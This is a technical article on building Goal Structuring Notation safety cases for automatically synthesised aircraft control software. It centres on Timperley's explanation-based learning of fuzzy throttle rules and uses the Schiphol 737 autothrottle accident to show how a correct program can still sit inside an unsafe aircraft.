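# Generating safety cases for automatically synthesised control software

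## Synthesised control software and the safety case it needs

A controller is software that reads sensors and sets actuators (motors, valves, levers) so that a physical system behaves as wanted. An airliner's autothrottle, for example, reads the airspeed, the height above the ground and the position of the wing flaps, and moves the throttle levers. It pushes them forward when the aircraft flies slower than the speed the pilots have selected, pulls them back when it flies faster, and pulls them back to idle just before touchdown.

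Programmers write much control software by hand, but it can also be synthesised, meaning that a machine produces it from a model, a formal specification, a set of rules or data. Like any other controller, a synthesised one needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A machine can also draft part of that argument, provided the synthesis has left a usable record of how it produced the controller.

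### Four ways to synthesise a throttle controller

Probably the most familiar route in industry starts from a block diagram. An engineer draws the controller in a tool such as Simulink, as boxes connected by signal lines. One box compares the height reading with a constant, and another switches between holding speed and idling. A code generator translates the drawing into C. *Building Heterogeneous Safety Cases for Automatically Generated Code*, a 2011 conference paper by Basir, Denney and Fischer, describes NASA doing this for the guidance, navigation and control software of its Constellation spacecraft programme. It lists benefits including higher productivity, shorter turnaround and the elimination of manual coding errors. The generator only translates, since the engineer has already decided how the controller behaves.

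An engineer who uses a formal specification makes fewer design decisions herself. She writes logical formulas that state what must always hold (for example, that thrust never drops to idle above a certain height) and what the controller may assume about its surroundings. An algorithm then searches for a controller that keeps the required formulas true under every behaviour of the surroundings that the assumptions allow. In simpler settings, it can also report that no such controller exists. If the algorithm and its implementation are sound, the controller meets the requirements by construction as long as the surroundings behave as assumed, a condition that is easy to overlook.

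Synthesis can also start from expert knowledge. Timperley (2015), in *The Integration of Explanation-Based Learning and Fuzzy Control*, built a throttle controller this way and flew it in simulation on an all-electric glider and an Airbus A320. The expert supplies general control strategies, and explanation-based learning specialises them into rules for the aircraft at hand. This method uses background knowledge to prove why one example satisfies a goal, then keeps the conditions of the proof. The results are fuzzy IF-THEN rules, which use words such as "low" and "high" to stand for overlapping ranges of numbers. In one of Timperley's examples, an altitude of 800 metres counts as low to degree 0.6 and as high to degree 0.4. Deriving rules takes much more computing than executing them, so his design for an unmanned aircraft derives them on a ground station and puts only the finished rules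 on board.

Engineers can train a neural network to set the throttle without writing a diagram, formula or rule. They give it recorded flights to imitate, or run it in a simulator and score the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until the throttle settings are good enough. The weights may well encode something equivalent to "idle just before touchdown", but usually nobody can locate it.

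### What a safety case contains

UK Defence Standard 00-56, as Basir and colleagues quote it, requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". For generated software, comprehensibility is the hardest of the three to achieve. "Assurance case" is strictly the wider term, because it also covers arguments about security and other properties, but many engineers use the two terms interchangeably.

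Timperley and Basir and colleagues both draw their safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram notation that came out of the University of York in the early 1990s. Version 3 of its definition is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club. The nodes are these:

- A goal (a rectangle) states one claim, as a full sentence.
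- A strategy (a parallelogram) describes the reasoning by which lower goals support a higher one.
- A solution (a circle) points to a piece of evidence, such as a test report, and makes no claim itself.
- A context node gives the information in which to read a claim or strategy: a flight phase, a list of hazards, the definition of a term.
- An assumption (an oval with the letter A) is a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support.
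- A justification (an oval with the letter J) gives the reason for including or wording a claim, or for choosing a strategy.
- An undeveloped goal (a rectangle with a hollow diamond at its foot) is a claim that has no support yet, openly marked as such.

Arrows with solid heads run from a claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to context, assumptions and justifications. A strategy may not link directly to a solution. There must be a goal between them, so that the author has to write down what the evidence is supposed to show. Loops are also forbidden, so a claim cannot indirectly support itself.

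A case for the autothrottle needs only five nodes to be instructive. The "flare" in it is the nose-up manoeuvre just before touchdown.

| Node | Kind | Text | Place in the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | The autothrottle does not reduce thrust to idle before the flare | Top claim |
| C1 | Context | Approach and landing; the flare begins at 27 feet | Context of G1 |
| G2 | Goal | The code commands idle thrust only when its height input is below 27 feet | Supports G1 |
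| Sn1 | Solution | Proof report for the thrust-mode code | Supports G2 |
| G3 | Undeveloped goal | The height input matches the aircraft's real height | Supports G1 |

An author could insert a strategy, such as "Argument over the code and the data it receives", between G1 and the two lower goals. This would help the reader without changing the logic, since a strategy only describes an inference that the links already assert. Redrawing G3 as an assumption would change much more, because a reviewer will ask when an undeveloped goal will be supported, whereas an assumption on the same subject looks finished. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group is explicit that using the notation does not make an argument true, and choosing an assumption over an undeveloped goal is one way a tidy diagram can hide a gap in the argument.

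### A correct program in an unsafe aircraft

The five-node case is an illustration that uses numbers from a real autothrottle. On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam Schiphol, and nine people died. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the left radio altimeter passed a height of −8 feet to the autothrottle. The altimeter system classed that reading as valid, so the autothrottle did not switch to the right-hand altimeter, which was working. The flaps were also in the required position, so the autothrottle entered a landing mode that normally starts only below 27 feet, and cut the thrust to idle.

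The autopilot, meanwhile, was receiving the correct height from the right-hand altimeter, and it kept raising the nose to hold the glide path as the speed fell. The stall warning came at 460 feet. The first officer pushed the throttle levers forward, the captain took over, and the autothrottle, still engaged, pulled the levers back. Full thrust came nine seconds after the warning began, when the aircraft was too low to recover. The crew contributed greatly to this by not monitoring the speed and pitch and by not carrying out the stall recovery properly.

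Suppose the specification for that mode read "reduce thrust to idle when the height input is below 27 feet and the flaps are at position 15 or beyond". Judging by the mode conditions in the accident report, the software met it. A program is correct when it meets its specification, but a system is safe when its hazards, the states that can lead to harm, are under control. In the five-node case, G2 is a claim about correctness, and Sn1 could fully support it even when G3 is false and the aircraft crashes.

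Timperley points out that software is hazardous only through what it controls. A safety argument therefore has to start from the aircraft's hazards and show how far each one depends on the software. The worse the hazard, the more confidence is needed in the software, and still more is needed where the software can cause the hazard without an independent failure elsewhere. Before the Schiphol crash, Boeing and many airlines knew about the altimeter trouble but did not consider it a safety problem (Dutch Safety Board, 2010). Other crews had always coped, and most cases went unreported.

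Software can also be incorrect without being unsafe. An autothrottle that settles half a knot away from its specified speed is incorrect but harms nobody. Aviation guidelines call for more evidence of correctness as the consequences of failure get worse, but Timperley considers it unresolved whether more correctness brings more confidence in safety. This doubt matters especially for synthesis, because its main strength is matching a source exactly. A controller that matches its diagram or formulas exactly also reproduces every hazard their author overlooked.

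### Why synthesis makes the case harder

A reviewer puzzled by a line of handwritten code can ask the programmer what it is for, but generated code has no programmer to ask. The engineer who drew the diagram can explain the boxes, but she may never have looked at the line in question. Basir and colleagues report frequent concern that generated code is hard to understand, and they argue that some understanding of why the code is safe helps the wider certification effort.

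Anyone can read a fuzzy rule, but Timperley points out that the rule contains no information about how it was derived. An expert who wrote "IF altitude is high THEN throttle is low" may have wanted to save the battery or to keep the aircraft from overspeeding. The two reasons stop holding under different conditions, and a reviewer cannot tell from the rule alone which one the expert had in mind. Neural networks pose a deeper difficulty. One common style of safety argument appeals to the quality of the development process, but Timperley notes that there is no clear link between how a network is developed and whether it behaves safely.

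The generator is a further source of doubt. If everyone trusted it, a good argument about the diagram would also apply to the code. Regulators can qualify a generator, which means formally accepting that its output needs less checking. Basir and colleagues wrote in 2011 that code generators typically were not qualified, because the process is expensive and a project has to repeat it for its own use of the tool and for every new version. Even a reputable generator's output needs checking, because users modify and configure the tool. Basir and colleagues also observe that black-box verification of selected properties of the code only replaces trust in the generator with trust in the verifier.

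If an engineer changes one constant in the diagram and runs the generator again, the result is a new program, but the existing safety argument is about the old one. Such an argument can be closely tied to one particular output. In the safety case that Basir and colleagues generated for a spacecraft's attitude software, the nodes name the release of the code generator, the configuration set, the source files and individual line numbers. A regenerated file might behave identically and still leave those nodes pointing at the wrong lines. The more dangerous possibility is that the behaviour changes while the old argument still reads well. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) cites earlier findings that the upkeep of safety cases is largely manual, costly and error-prone, which supports the worry that engineers can regenerate code far faster than they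 can re-argue its safety by hand. This seems the best reason for generating the argument along with the code.

### The record that synthesis leaves

Anyone building or judging a safety case for a synthesised controller should first check what record of the synthesis exists, because that record limits the kind of argument a machine can draft from it.

- A derivation, meaning the chain of rules and facts that produced a control rule (explanation-based learning keeps it as a tree, the explanation structure), can feed an argument that traces each control action back to expert knowledge and observed conditions.
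- A proof about the code can feed an argument that the code satisfies a stated property whenever the assumptions of the proof hold.
- A model with requirements can feed an argument that takes the requirements one at a time and cites a verification result for each.
- Trained weights alone can feed only an argument from the outside, built on trials, on the training data and process, and on a separate monitor that can step in when the network misbehaves.

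None of these would have supplied the missing support for G3. G3 is about the altimeter, and a record of how the controller was produced contains no evidence about whether the altimeter is accurate. At most, the record can show that the controller depends on the altimeter's reading, which is useful to whoever has to find that evidence.

Researchers are actively working on models that come with requirements. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) starts from a robot's control model in RoboChart, a modelling language with a precise mathematical meaning. Templates turn structured English requirements into formal assertions. Model checkers, which explore the model's possible states, and theorem provers, which construct proofs, then check these assertions, and the results go into the safety case automatically as evidence.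 The pipeline in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* likewise converts properties and results from the model checker PRISM into GSN, with a radiation-inspection scenario as its case study. Both approaches check the model, so if separate code runs on the robot, somebody still has to argue that the code matches the model.

For trained weights, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of argument templates under contract to Dstl, the UK's defence science laboratory. The templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a monitor around a machine-learned component, the learned component itself and later changes to the system. They also allow for "defeaters", explicit reasons for doubting a claim, such as a suspicion that testing covered too little. The learned component in their example is a sensor, whereas a network that sets the throttle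 acts on the aircraft directly, so how far the templates apply to such a network is a matter of judgement.

The synthesis method does not determine which record a project ends up with. A project that starts from a block diagram without written requirements has a model but nothing to check it against. Timperley's rules have a derivation only as long as someone keeps the tree, so a project that stores only the finished rules has lost the part a safety case most needs. It is therefore worth asking which record the project will have before running the generator.

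A project can sometimes repair a poor record afterwards. AutoCert, the tool Basir and colleagues used for their safety cases, works on the finished C code and needs no access to the generator's internals. It recognises the idioms that the generator uses repeatedly, infers from them what should be true at key points in the program, and turns those statements into logical formulas for an automated theorem prover. A project that began with only a diagram and its code can get a proof this way. The method relies on generated code being repetitive, and a file of trained weights has no comparable idioms.

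## How explanation-based learning produces control rules

A derivation is probably the most readable record synthesis can leave, and Timperley's throttle controller has one for every rule. His thesis, written at the University of Central Lancashire with BAE Systems as industrial partner, addresses unmanned aircraft whose operators want to change the hardware between missions. New hardware can require new control rules and another round of certification. In his design, the expert's general strategy stays the same, and the program derives new rules from it for each aircraft.

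Explanation-based learning suits producing control rules because it needs only one example, whereas many machine-learning methods have to compare a large number. *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) proposed a common framework for several existing programs that worked this way.

### The parts of an explanation

An explanation starts from a goal, the statement that the program has to prove. Timperley's goal is `reduce(throttle,N)`, meaning "bring the throttle down to N", where the program must find the value of N. The example is a set of readings that describe the state of the aircraft at one moment. Each reading has already been converted from a number into one of seven words (none, tiny, small, medium, large, huge, full), as in `reporting(throttle,tiny)`.

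The domain theory is the set of facts and rules that an expert has written in advance. Here is the short part that produces throttle rules, with some variables renamed. "Height to go" is the height the aircraft must still gain to reach the next checkpoint.

| Conclusion | Conditions | In words |
|---|---|---|
| `reduce(I,N)` | `reporting(I,X)`, `intend(I,N)`, `bigger(X,N)` | Bring control I down to N if the strategy intends N and the present setting is bigger |
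| `intend(throttle,N)` | `reporting(climb,C)`, `reporting(height_to_go,H)`, `same(H,C)`, `one_smaller(throttle,N)` | Intend a lower throttle if the climb matches the height to go |
| `intend(throttle,N)` | As above, with `smaller(H,C)` in place of `same(H,C)` | Intend a lower throttle if the climb exceeds the height to go |
| `one_smaller(I,Y)` | `reporting(I,X)`, `smaller(Y,X)` | Y is a step down from the present setting of I |
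| `smaller(Y,X)` | `bigger(X,Y)` | Y is smaller than X if X is bigger than Y |
| `bigger(X,Y)` | `!same(X,Y)`, `bigger(X,Z)`, `bigger(Z,Y)` | X is bigger than Y if they differ and Z lies between them |
| `same(X,X)` | (fact) | Every word is the same as itself |
| `bigger(tiny,none)` and so on up to `bigger(full,huge)` | (facts) | The order of the seven words |

The program works backwards from the goal. It looks for a rule whose conclusion can be made identical to the goal by giving the variables suitable values, which is called unification. The rule's conditions become new goals, and the program repeats the process for each one. This builds a tree, called the explanation structure, downwards from the goal until every branch ends in an operational node, a leaf that the program accepts without further proof. In Timperley's controller, the operational nodes are the readings and the basic facts.

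Operationality, the criterion for where an explanation may stop, was contested from early on. Dejong and Mooney's *Explanation-Based Learning* listed its treatment among the main faults of the 1986 framework. The criterion was first meant to limit computing time, since a learned rule is worth having only if it saves more computation than it uses. In a safety case, it also lets a sensor reading count as true simply because it arrived, so an altimeter reading of −8 feet, like the one in the Schiphol accident, would be a leaf of the explanation tree with no further support.

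### One rule in full

If the throttle reads "tiny" and the climb and the height to go both read "none", the aircraft is flying level at its target height with a little power on.

1. The goal `reduce(throttle,N)` unifies with `reduce(I,N)` if I is the throttle. The program now has to prove `reporting(throttle,X)`, `intend(throttle,N)` and `bigger(X,N)`.
2. The reading `reporting(throttle,tiny)` proves the condition on the present setting and gives X the value "tiny".
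3. Two rules conclude `intend(throttle,N)`, and the program tries the one for matching readings. The climb and the height to go are both "none", so it needs `same(none,none)`, which unifies with the fact `same(X,X)`.
4. The same rule needs `one_smaller(throttle,N)`, and therefore a word smaller than "tiny". The fact `bigger(tiny,none)` supplies one, and N becomes "none".
5. The remaining condition, `bigger(X,N)`, now reads `bigger(tiny,none)`, which is a fact. Every branch has reached a leaf, and the program has proved `reduce(throttle,none)`.

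The finished explanation structure looks like this:

```
reduce(throttle,none)
├─ reporting(throttle,tiny)             reading
├─ intend(throttle,none)
│  ├─ reporting(climb,none)             reading
│  ├─ reporting(height_to_go,none)      reading
│  ├─ same(none,none)                   fact
│  └─ one_smaller(throttle,none)
│     ├─ reporting(throttle,tiny)       reading (repeated)
│     └─ smaller(none,tiny)
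│        └─ bigger(tiny,none)           fact
└─ bigger(tiny,none)                    fact
```

This proof succeeded at the first attempt, but many do not. One of the rules for the A320 covers an aircraft with full throttle, a "full" climb and a height to go of "none". The rule for matching readings fails because "none" and "full" are different words. The program then backtracks: it returns to the last point where it had a choice and tries another option, in this case the rule for a climb that exceeds the height to go. If no options were left, the explanation would fail and the program would produce no control rule.

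The second attempt requires a proof that "full" is bigger than "none". No single fact states this, so the program has to chain through the words in between. The chaining rule first requires `!same(full,none)`, where the exclamation mark means "not". The program tries to prove that the two words are the same, fails, and takes the failure as proof that they differ, which is called negation as failure. This is harmless here because the expert has written out the complete order of the seven words. It would be much less safe with a condition such as "the altimeter is not faulty", because the program would accept that condition whenever it could not prove a fault from the domain theory.

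### From the proof to the fuzzy rule

Timperley's Algorithm 1 turns the tree into a rule that a fuzzy controller can execute. It writes "IF" and goes through the leaves. Whenever a leaf is a reading it has not used yet, it adds the name and the word, joining the entries with "AND". It then writes "THEN", followed by the name and the word in the goal. Timperley's tables of rules label the climb reading "energy" and the height to go "indicated climb", so in his terms the tree above becomes:

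IF throttle is tiny AND energy is none AND indicated climb is none THEN throttle is none.

The algorithm discards the comparisons `same(none,none)` and `bigger(tiny,none)`, along with every node between the goal and the leaves. The controller does not need them, since it only has to recognise a state and act. Without them, however, a reader cannot tell whether the rule lowers the throttle because there is no height left to gain or because the climb matches the height to go. The full tree shows that the reason is the match, so the same strategy would also lower the throttle if both readings were "medium".

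However, the tree does not explain why a climb that matches the height to go should lead to less thrust. Timperley explains in his text that the strategy assumes upward motion should be proportional to the climb still wanted. The domain theory contains the strategy but not this assumption, so a program that works from the tree cannot recover it.

Algorithm 1 also works on the specific tree, before explanation-based learning generalises it by replacing particular values with variables, because a fuzzy rule needs actual words. The drawback is that one strategy becomes dozens of rules, one for each combination of words that describes a situation the aircraft meets.

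### Why the aircraft only executes the rules

Certification is another reason, besides the computing load, to keep the derivation on the ground. Timperley read the aviation guidelines as forbidding flight control software to change its response to a situation after deployment. His solution is to let the program learn offline and to release the rules in batches. The controller on board then contains only what the program had learned by the time of release, and people can examine each batch before it flies.

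He compares this with gain scheduling, an established technique in which engineers compute a controller's settings in advance for each operating condition and store them in a table. The stored settings make the response predictable, which helps to demonstrate that the controller is deterministic, meaning that the same input state always leads to the same control action. A fixed set of fuzzy rules can be similarly predictable, provided the number ranges behind the words are also fixed.

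The rule base depends heavily on the training flights, because the program derives a rule only when it meets a situation that needs one. This keeps the rule base small and makes it a kind of record of how the aircraft has flown, but a situation missing from training has no rule of its own. Timperley names the need for time and high-quality simulation as a limitation.

### The simulated flights

Timperley ran his test flights in X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator, first with the electric glider (an EMG-5) and then with the A320. Each flight took off from Dunedin International Airport in New Zealand and passed five checkpoints at elevations between 600 and 2,000 feet. He planned the flights in sets of 50, to even out variations in the simulator. The domain theory could only lower the throttle, because he had removed a strategy for raising it so that he could study reduction alone. An autopilot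 supplied the increases, and the system alternated between the outputs of the autopilot and the fuzzy controller, taking each at 10 Hz.

Without that opposition, the rule derived above would be alarming, because it shuts off the power of an aircraft in level flight. Timperley also disabled the controller for a few seconds after take-off to keep it from interfering with the climb. So any safety argument for these rules also has to cover the autopilot and the switching between the two systems.

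The program produced clearly different rules for the two aircraft. A count of the rules listed in the thesis gives:

| | Electric glider | Airbus A320 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules listed | 32 | 41 |
| Rules for a climb that matches the height to go | 32 | 6 |
| Rules for a climb that exceeds the height to go | 0 | 35 |
| Flight that produced the last listed rule | 40 | 46 |

Timperley expected such a difference. The airliner has far more thrust to spare, so it spends more time climbing harder than it needs to. However, the A320 also appeared to have a different autopilot, which counted a checkpoint as passed from further away and so cut the route short. Some of the A320 rules conflict with one another.

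For the glider, Timperley reports that new rules stopped appearing after 44 flights, although the last rule in his list comes from flight 40. He then flew 20 more flights with the resulting rule base. Seven words for each of three readings make 343 combinations. The domain theory can derive a rule for 168 of them, but the glider had encountered only 32 of those. The A320 was still producing new rules in flight 46 of 50, so there is very little evidence that its rule base was complete.

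The glider finished with more charge in its battery when the learned rules were active. Timperley presents the saving in graphs and gives no percentage, so its size is hard to say. Part of it came from the glider doing less work, because it climbed more gently and levelled off just short of 1,500 feet on its first climb. To check how much this mattered, he flew another 50 flights without the learned rules and with lower checkpoints, at 500 to 1,600 feet. He concluded that lower altitude alone did not appear to explain the whole saving. That seems a fair reading, but it rests on a comparison of two averaged battery curves.

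The baseline is a bigger weakness. X-Plane's own auto-throttle would have overwritten the controller's output, so Timperley wrote a replacement that commands full throttle to climb and zero throttle to descend. Almost anything that moderates such a crude system ought to save energy. He did not compare his method with another technique, and he notes that the simulator lacks the auto-throttle that industry uses. He reports that the learned rules also reduced fuel use on the A320 once the rule base was complete, though the differences were small compared with the fuel on board. In flight 23 the autopilot took a significantly different route and produced an anomalous result.

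The experiments therefore support the fairly narrow conclusion that the derived rules carry out the strategy in the domain theory on two very different aircraft. They are weak evidence that the strategy is a good way to save energy. They were not designed to test hazards such as a stall, so they provide little evidence about whether the rules are safe.

### Rules derived by analogy

The program can only prove what its domain theory covers. If an engineer replaces a battery with a fuel cell and the rules cover only batteries, the explanation reaches a condition that the program cannot prove, which Timperley calls an impasse. He extended the method so that the program can continue by analogy, and later published the algorithm with Mokhtar and colleagues in a journal article, *Explanation-based learning with analogy for impasse resolution* (2016).

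When the program reaches an impasse, it takes the concept that failed, here "battery", and looks for another concept that applies to the same object, here "fuel cell". It compares their definitions and forms a more general concept from what they share. Both require something, give off waste and produce energy, so the general concept is roughly "power source". The program uses it to justify replacing "battery" with "fuel cell" in the rule. A rule that a battery can supply any demand below its maximum output then covers the fuel cell too. If several analogies are possible, the program prefers the one with the most shared terms.

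The analogy in that example works well, but Timperley gives another that does not. The definitions of an airspeed sensor and a combustion engine can also look alike, so the system might take a rule that lets it switch off an idle sensor and apply it to the engine. The domain theory in his example contains nothing about flight mechanics that would prevent this. A deduced rule deserves as much confidence as the domain theory it comes from, whereas a rule reached by analogy also depends on a guess.

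The flight results were mixed. Timperley gave the program a strategy for the throttle and asked it for rules to limit pitch, which it could derive only by analogy. The rules worked indirectly, by altering the height to go that the auto-throttle received. At 10 Hz the program produced 25 rules, and the glider generally ended flights with less charge than without them, probably because it lost height late in the flight and took a longer path to the last checkpoint. Timperley then tried four slower rates, but no rate was clearly best. At 4 Hz, for example, the remaining charge generally improved but fell significantly in later flights. The trial is also a weak test of how the program would handle unanticipated hardware, because Timperley had added descriptions to the domain theory to make these particular analogies available.

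Algorithm 1 leaves the analogy out of the finished fuzzy rule, so a rule based on a resemblance looks the same as one based on a proof, and only the explanation structure shows the difference. Timperley describes the controller with analogy as "not currently certifiable" and admits that it is unclear how such a rule could be certified. He suggests simulating each such rule, bounding its effects and arguing for it separately, as far as its interaction with the other rules permits.

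## Turning an explanation into a safety case

Algorithm 1 discards most of the explanation structure, but the program has already built the full tree, which Timperley also uses to create a safety argument. He wanted the argument to change along with the control rules, without people rewriting it by hand each time. *Adaptive Safety Arguments and Explanation-Based Learning* (Timperley, Mokhtar and Howe, 2013), a workshop paper, had already observed that an explanation structure resembles a GSN diagram, but it went no further. In his thesis, Timperley redraws the explanation in GSN and then has a program attach safety claims to it, which produces one safety case for each control rule. He calls these cases skeletal because the structure of the argument is in place but much of the evidence is missing or only named.

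### Redrawing the explanation in GSN

Timperley pairs the parts of an explanation with GSN nodes as follows:

| In the explanation structure | In GSN |
|---|---|
| Hierarchy built by breaking down goals | Hierarchy built by breaking down goals |
| Goal | Goal |
| Match with an observation, such as a sensor reading | Solution |
| Match with domain knowledge | Sub-goal or strategy |
| Precondition | Context |
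| Gap in the domain knowledge | Undeveloped goal |

An explanation most closely resembles a safety case in how a parent depends on its children. The rule for `reduce(I,N)` needs all three of its conditions, and together they are sufficient. GSN links between claims work the same way. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group treats the links below a claim as one indivisible assertion that the supporting claims, if true, are sufficient to establish it.

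Goals fit less well, because `reduce(throttle,none)` is an action and a GSN goal must be a claim that is either true or false. A reader can turn the action into a claim such as "The strategy calls for no throttle in this state". The explanation supports that claim, but it doesn't show that cutting the throttle is safe in this state, which is what a certifier wants to know.

Pairing a sensor reading with a solution is more misleading. A link from a goal to a solution means that the evidence is enough to establish the goal, but `reporting(throttle,tiny)` only records what a sensor reported at one moment. That is enough reason to apply a rule, but it isn't evidence that the sensor is right, let alone that the rule is safe. In his text, Timperley pairs every operational node with a solution, so basic facts such as `bigger(tiny,none)` also count as solutions, although they only define the expert's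 vocabulary.

The table lets an author represent domain knowledge as either a sub-goal or a strategy. A strategy contains no claim of its own, so if the author draws the rule "intend a lower throttle if the climb matches the height to go" as a strategy, the diagram does not require evidence that the rule is right.

Preconditions become weaker when an author redraws them as context. A proof fails if its precondition does not hold, but a context node only helps the reader interpret a claim. Timperley's examples do not test this pairing of preconditions with context, because all their context nodes come from the later step. A finished explanation also contains no gaps in knowledge, since every branch must reach a leaf before the program accepts the tree. Timperley concedes that undeveloped goals need no counterpart in the explanation. In practice, somebody who knows what the argument lacks has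 to add them.

The redrawn diagram explains how the program derived the rule but contains no safety claim. Timperley writes that an explanation structure alone would not be even a skeletal safety case, so he adds a second step.

### Attaching safety claims

The second step uses a safety domain theory, a separate set of rules that attaches safety claims, context and evidence to the nodes of an explanation. Its entries have the same form as those of the ordinary domain theory, except that their conditions are GSN nodes. One entry states that any node of the form `reduce(I,X)` gets the goal "Reduction of throttle does not lead to unsafe performance". The program works through the tree like this:

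1. It takes a node of the explanation and treats it as a new goal.
2. It finds every entry in the safety domain theory whose conclusion unifies with that node.
3. It adds the GSN nodes listed in those entries below the node. If the text contains a variable, the program fills it in, so "Link to sensor safety case for" ends with the name of the sensor.
4. It treats each added node as a goal in turn, and repeats the search until no more entries match.
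5. It moves on to the next node of the explanation.

An entry can be as general or as specific as its author likes. In a small demonstration, Timperley annotates a proof that "small" is smaller than "large". One entry applies to every `bigger(X,Y)` and another only to `bigger(medium,small)`, so the node `bigger(medium,small)` receives both notes.

Ordinary explanation-based learning would have used only one of the matches and kept the other in case the first failed. Entries in a safety domain theory, however, are separate concerns about the same node. If one entry is about the sensor and another is about the fuzzy ranges, resolving the first does not resolve the second. Adding all the matches is therefore consistent with GSN, where a claim requires every line of argument below it.

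Timperley also drops operationality as the stopping criterion, because it was meant to keep learned rules efficient and this step learns no rules. The more important reason is that a safety argument should include every relevant node, however long that makes it. A branch now ends only where no entry matches, so whoever writes the entries must avoid any that lead back to themselves. GSN also prohibits such loops.

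These changes make the second step quite unlike a proof. An ordinary explanation can fail, and the failure is informative, but the annotation cannot fail. A node without a matching entry stays bare, whether somebody has considered it and found no concern or nobody has thought about it at all. The program also receives no readings or facts at this stage, so it cannot check a safety claim. Unlike the explanation, which contains only what the program has proved, the annotations contain whatever someone wrote in the entries. Timperley outlines the original nodes in black and draws the added ones in blue, and readers should take that distinction seriously.

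### The tiny-to-none rule as a safety case

Timperley generated cases for three throttle rules: the glider rule that lowers the throttle from "tiny" to "none", whose derivation the previous section followed, and two A320 rules that lower it from "full" to "huge". His safety domain theory for them has 14 entries. The tree for the glider rule receives these annotations, shortened here:

| Node in the explanation | Attached directly | Below that |
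|---|---|---|
| `reduce` | Goal: reducing the throttle does not lead to unsafe performance | A claim about the ability to climb |
| `intend` | Goal: the inputs used to decide on a reduction are appropriate | Solution: the inputs approximate a gradient. Also marked undeveloped |
| `reporting`, for every reading | Context: does this sensor exist outside the simulator? Solution: link to the sensor's safety case. Goal: consider the effect of fuzzification on rule generation | Strategies about timing and the width of the fuzzy sets, three solutions, and a goal that the widths stay fixed after deployment |
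| `reporting`, for the height to go only | Context: the value comes from the flight plan, which is not the standard use of this input | Nothing |
| `one_smaller` | Goal: the next fuzzy set down is an appropriate output | Solution: link to a study of how the fineness of the fuzzy sets affects rule execution |

Fuzzification converts a number into a word such as "tiny", and a fuzzy set is the range of numbers the word stands for. The nodes `same`, `smaller` and `bigger` match no entry and stay bare.

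The annotations on the readings are probably the most useful part. Each reading now requires a safety case for its sensor, which is where an argument about a faulty altimeter would belong. The drawing is awkward, however, because GSN allows only goals and strategies to have support, so a reading that is already a solution should have nothing below it. It would be cleaner to draw the reading as a goal ("The throttle setting is tiny") and let the sensor's safety case support it.

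The note on the height to go records something that a fuzzy rule would never show. The simulator supplies this value through a variable called `vvi_dial_fpm`, a name that suggests a vertical speed in feet per minute. Anyone transferring the rules to a real aircraft would need to know that the controller uses it as a height. The note appears in the case only because somebody already knew this and wrote an entry for it.

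The explanation did not say why the climb is compared with the height to go. The goal under `intend` gives the reason, which is that the two inputs approximate a gradient. This is the designer's reasoning, and GSN has a justification node for it. Timperley's program handles only goals, strategies, solutions, contexts and undeveloped goals, so the reason has to appear as a solution and looks like evidence. The undeveloped marker beside it at least shows that the matter is still open.

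### Following the claim about climbing

The claim most directly concerned with the aircraft's safety is at the top of the tree:

```
reduce(throttle,none)
└─ Goal: Reduction of throttle does not lead to unsafe performance
   └─ Goal: The ability to climb is always maintained
      └─ Strategy: Switching mechanism competes with reduction rules
         ├─ Solution: study of switch settings over the flight envelope
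         ├─ Context: an increase strategy could also compete
         └─ Undeveloped
```

The flight envelope is the range of conditions in which the aircraft is meant to fly. The strategy is how the autopilot and the fuzzy controller alternated control of the throttle in Timperley's simulations.

When read as GSN, the upper link means that an aircraft is performing safely if it can always climb. This omits other ways low thrust can cause harm, such as the loss of speed at Schiphol. A safety engineer would want at least a separate claim about airspeed.

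The next link must connect "the autopilot competes" to "the ability to climb is always maintained". Equal turns at the throttle show that the autopilot has some influence, but not that the aircraft always gets enough thrust. Timperley evidently did not rely on competition alone, since he disabled the fuzzy controller around take-off, but the generated case omits that safeguard. The safeguard depends on separate rules that determine whether the aircraft is taxiing, taking off or flying. Those rules belong to the explanation of another goal, `state(X)`, and no node in the throttle tree refers to them, so no entry can attach a claim about them to that tree.

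No study exists for the solution at the bottom of the safety case. The closest the thesis comes is a trial of switching rates for the pitch rules, but that trial did not establish whether the aircraft could still climb from every state in its envelope.

The solution also connects directly to a strategy, which the current GSN standard does not permit. A goal between them would have been valuable here, because "A study of switch settings" could describe almost any experiment with the switch. An engineer would know what to test from a goal such as "At the chosen switching rate, the aircraft can reach its required climb rate from every state in the flight envelope".

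### Evidence still to come

The three cases contain nine different solutions. Three are links to sensor safety cases, four name a study or comparison that somebody would have to carry out, and two describe design decisions. None identifies a finished report. In GSN, using a solution means claiming that the evidence behind it is sufficient, so a reader who sees one at the end of every branch could easily think the case is complete. Marking the goals as undeveloped would have been more honest, but Timperley did this only twice in the 14 entries.

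One of the design decisions also fails to support the goal above it. The goal is that the system should not change the widths of its fuzzy sets after deployment, and the solution is to determine the sets by simulating the flight envelope. Timperley's fuzzy sets normally stretch to fit the range of values the system has met so far. He counts this as an advantage because the controller can then adjust to worn or upgraded hardware without new rules. Fixing the widths is the right choice for a controller that has to be predictable, but the evidence would have to show that the on-board software cannot alter them. Describing how they were first chosen does not show this.

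The tree is also too repetitive. The one for the glider rule has 11 nodes, including four readings, because the throttle reading occurs twice. Counting the matches shows that the 14 entries add 46 pieces of text to the tree, only 23 of them different. The branch about fuzzification has seven nodes and appears four times, which accounts for 28 of the 46. Timperley found the texts too long to fit in his diagrams, so he replaced them with numbers and printed a separate key.

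He proposes an extra pass through the tree before the annotation to mark repeated nodes, for example by counting them, so that an entry could apply only to the topmost one. It may be simpler to merge the four identical branches into a single shared one, since GSN allows a node to have several parents.

### Claims triggered by a name

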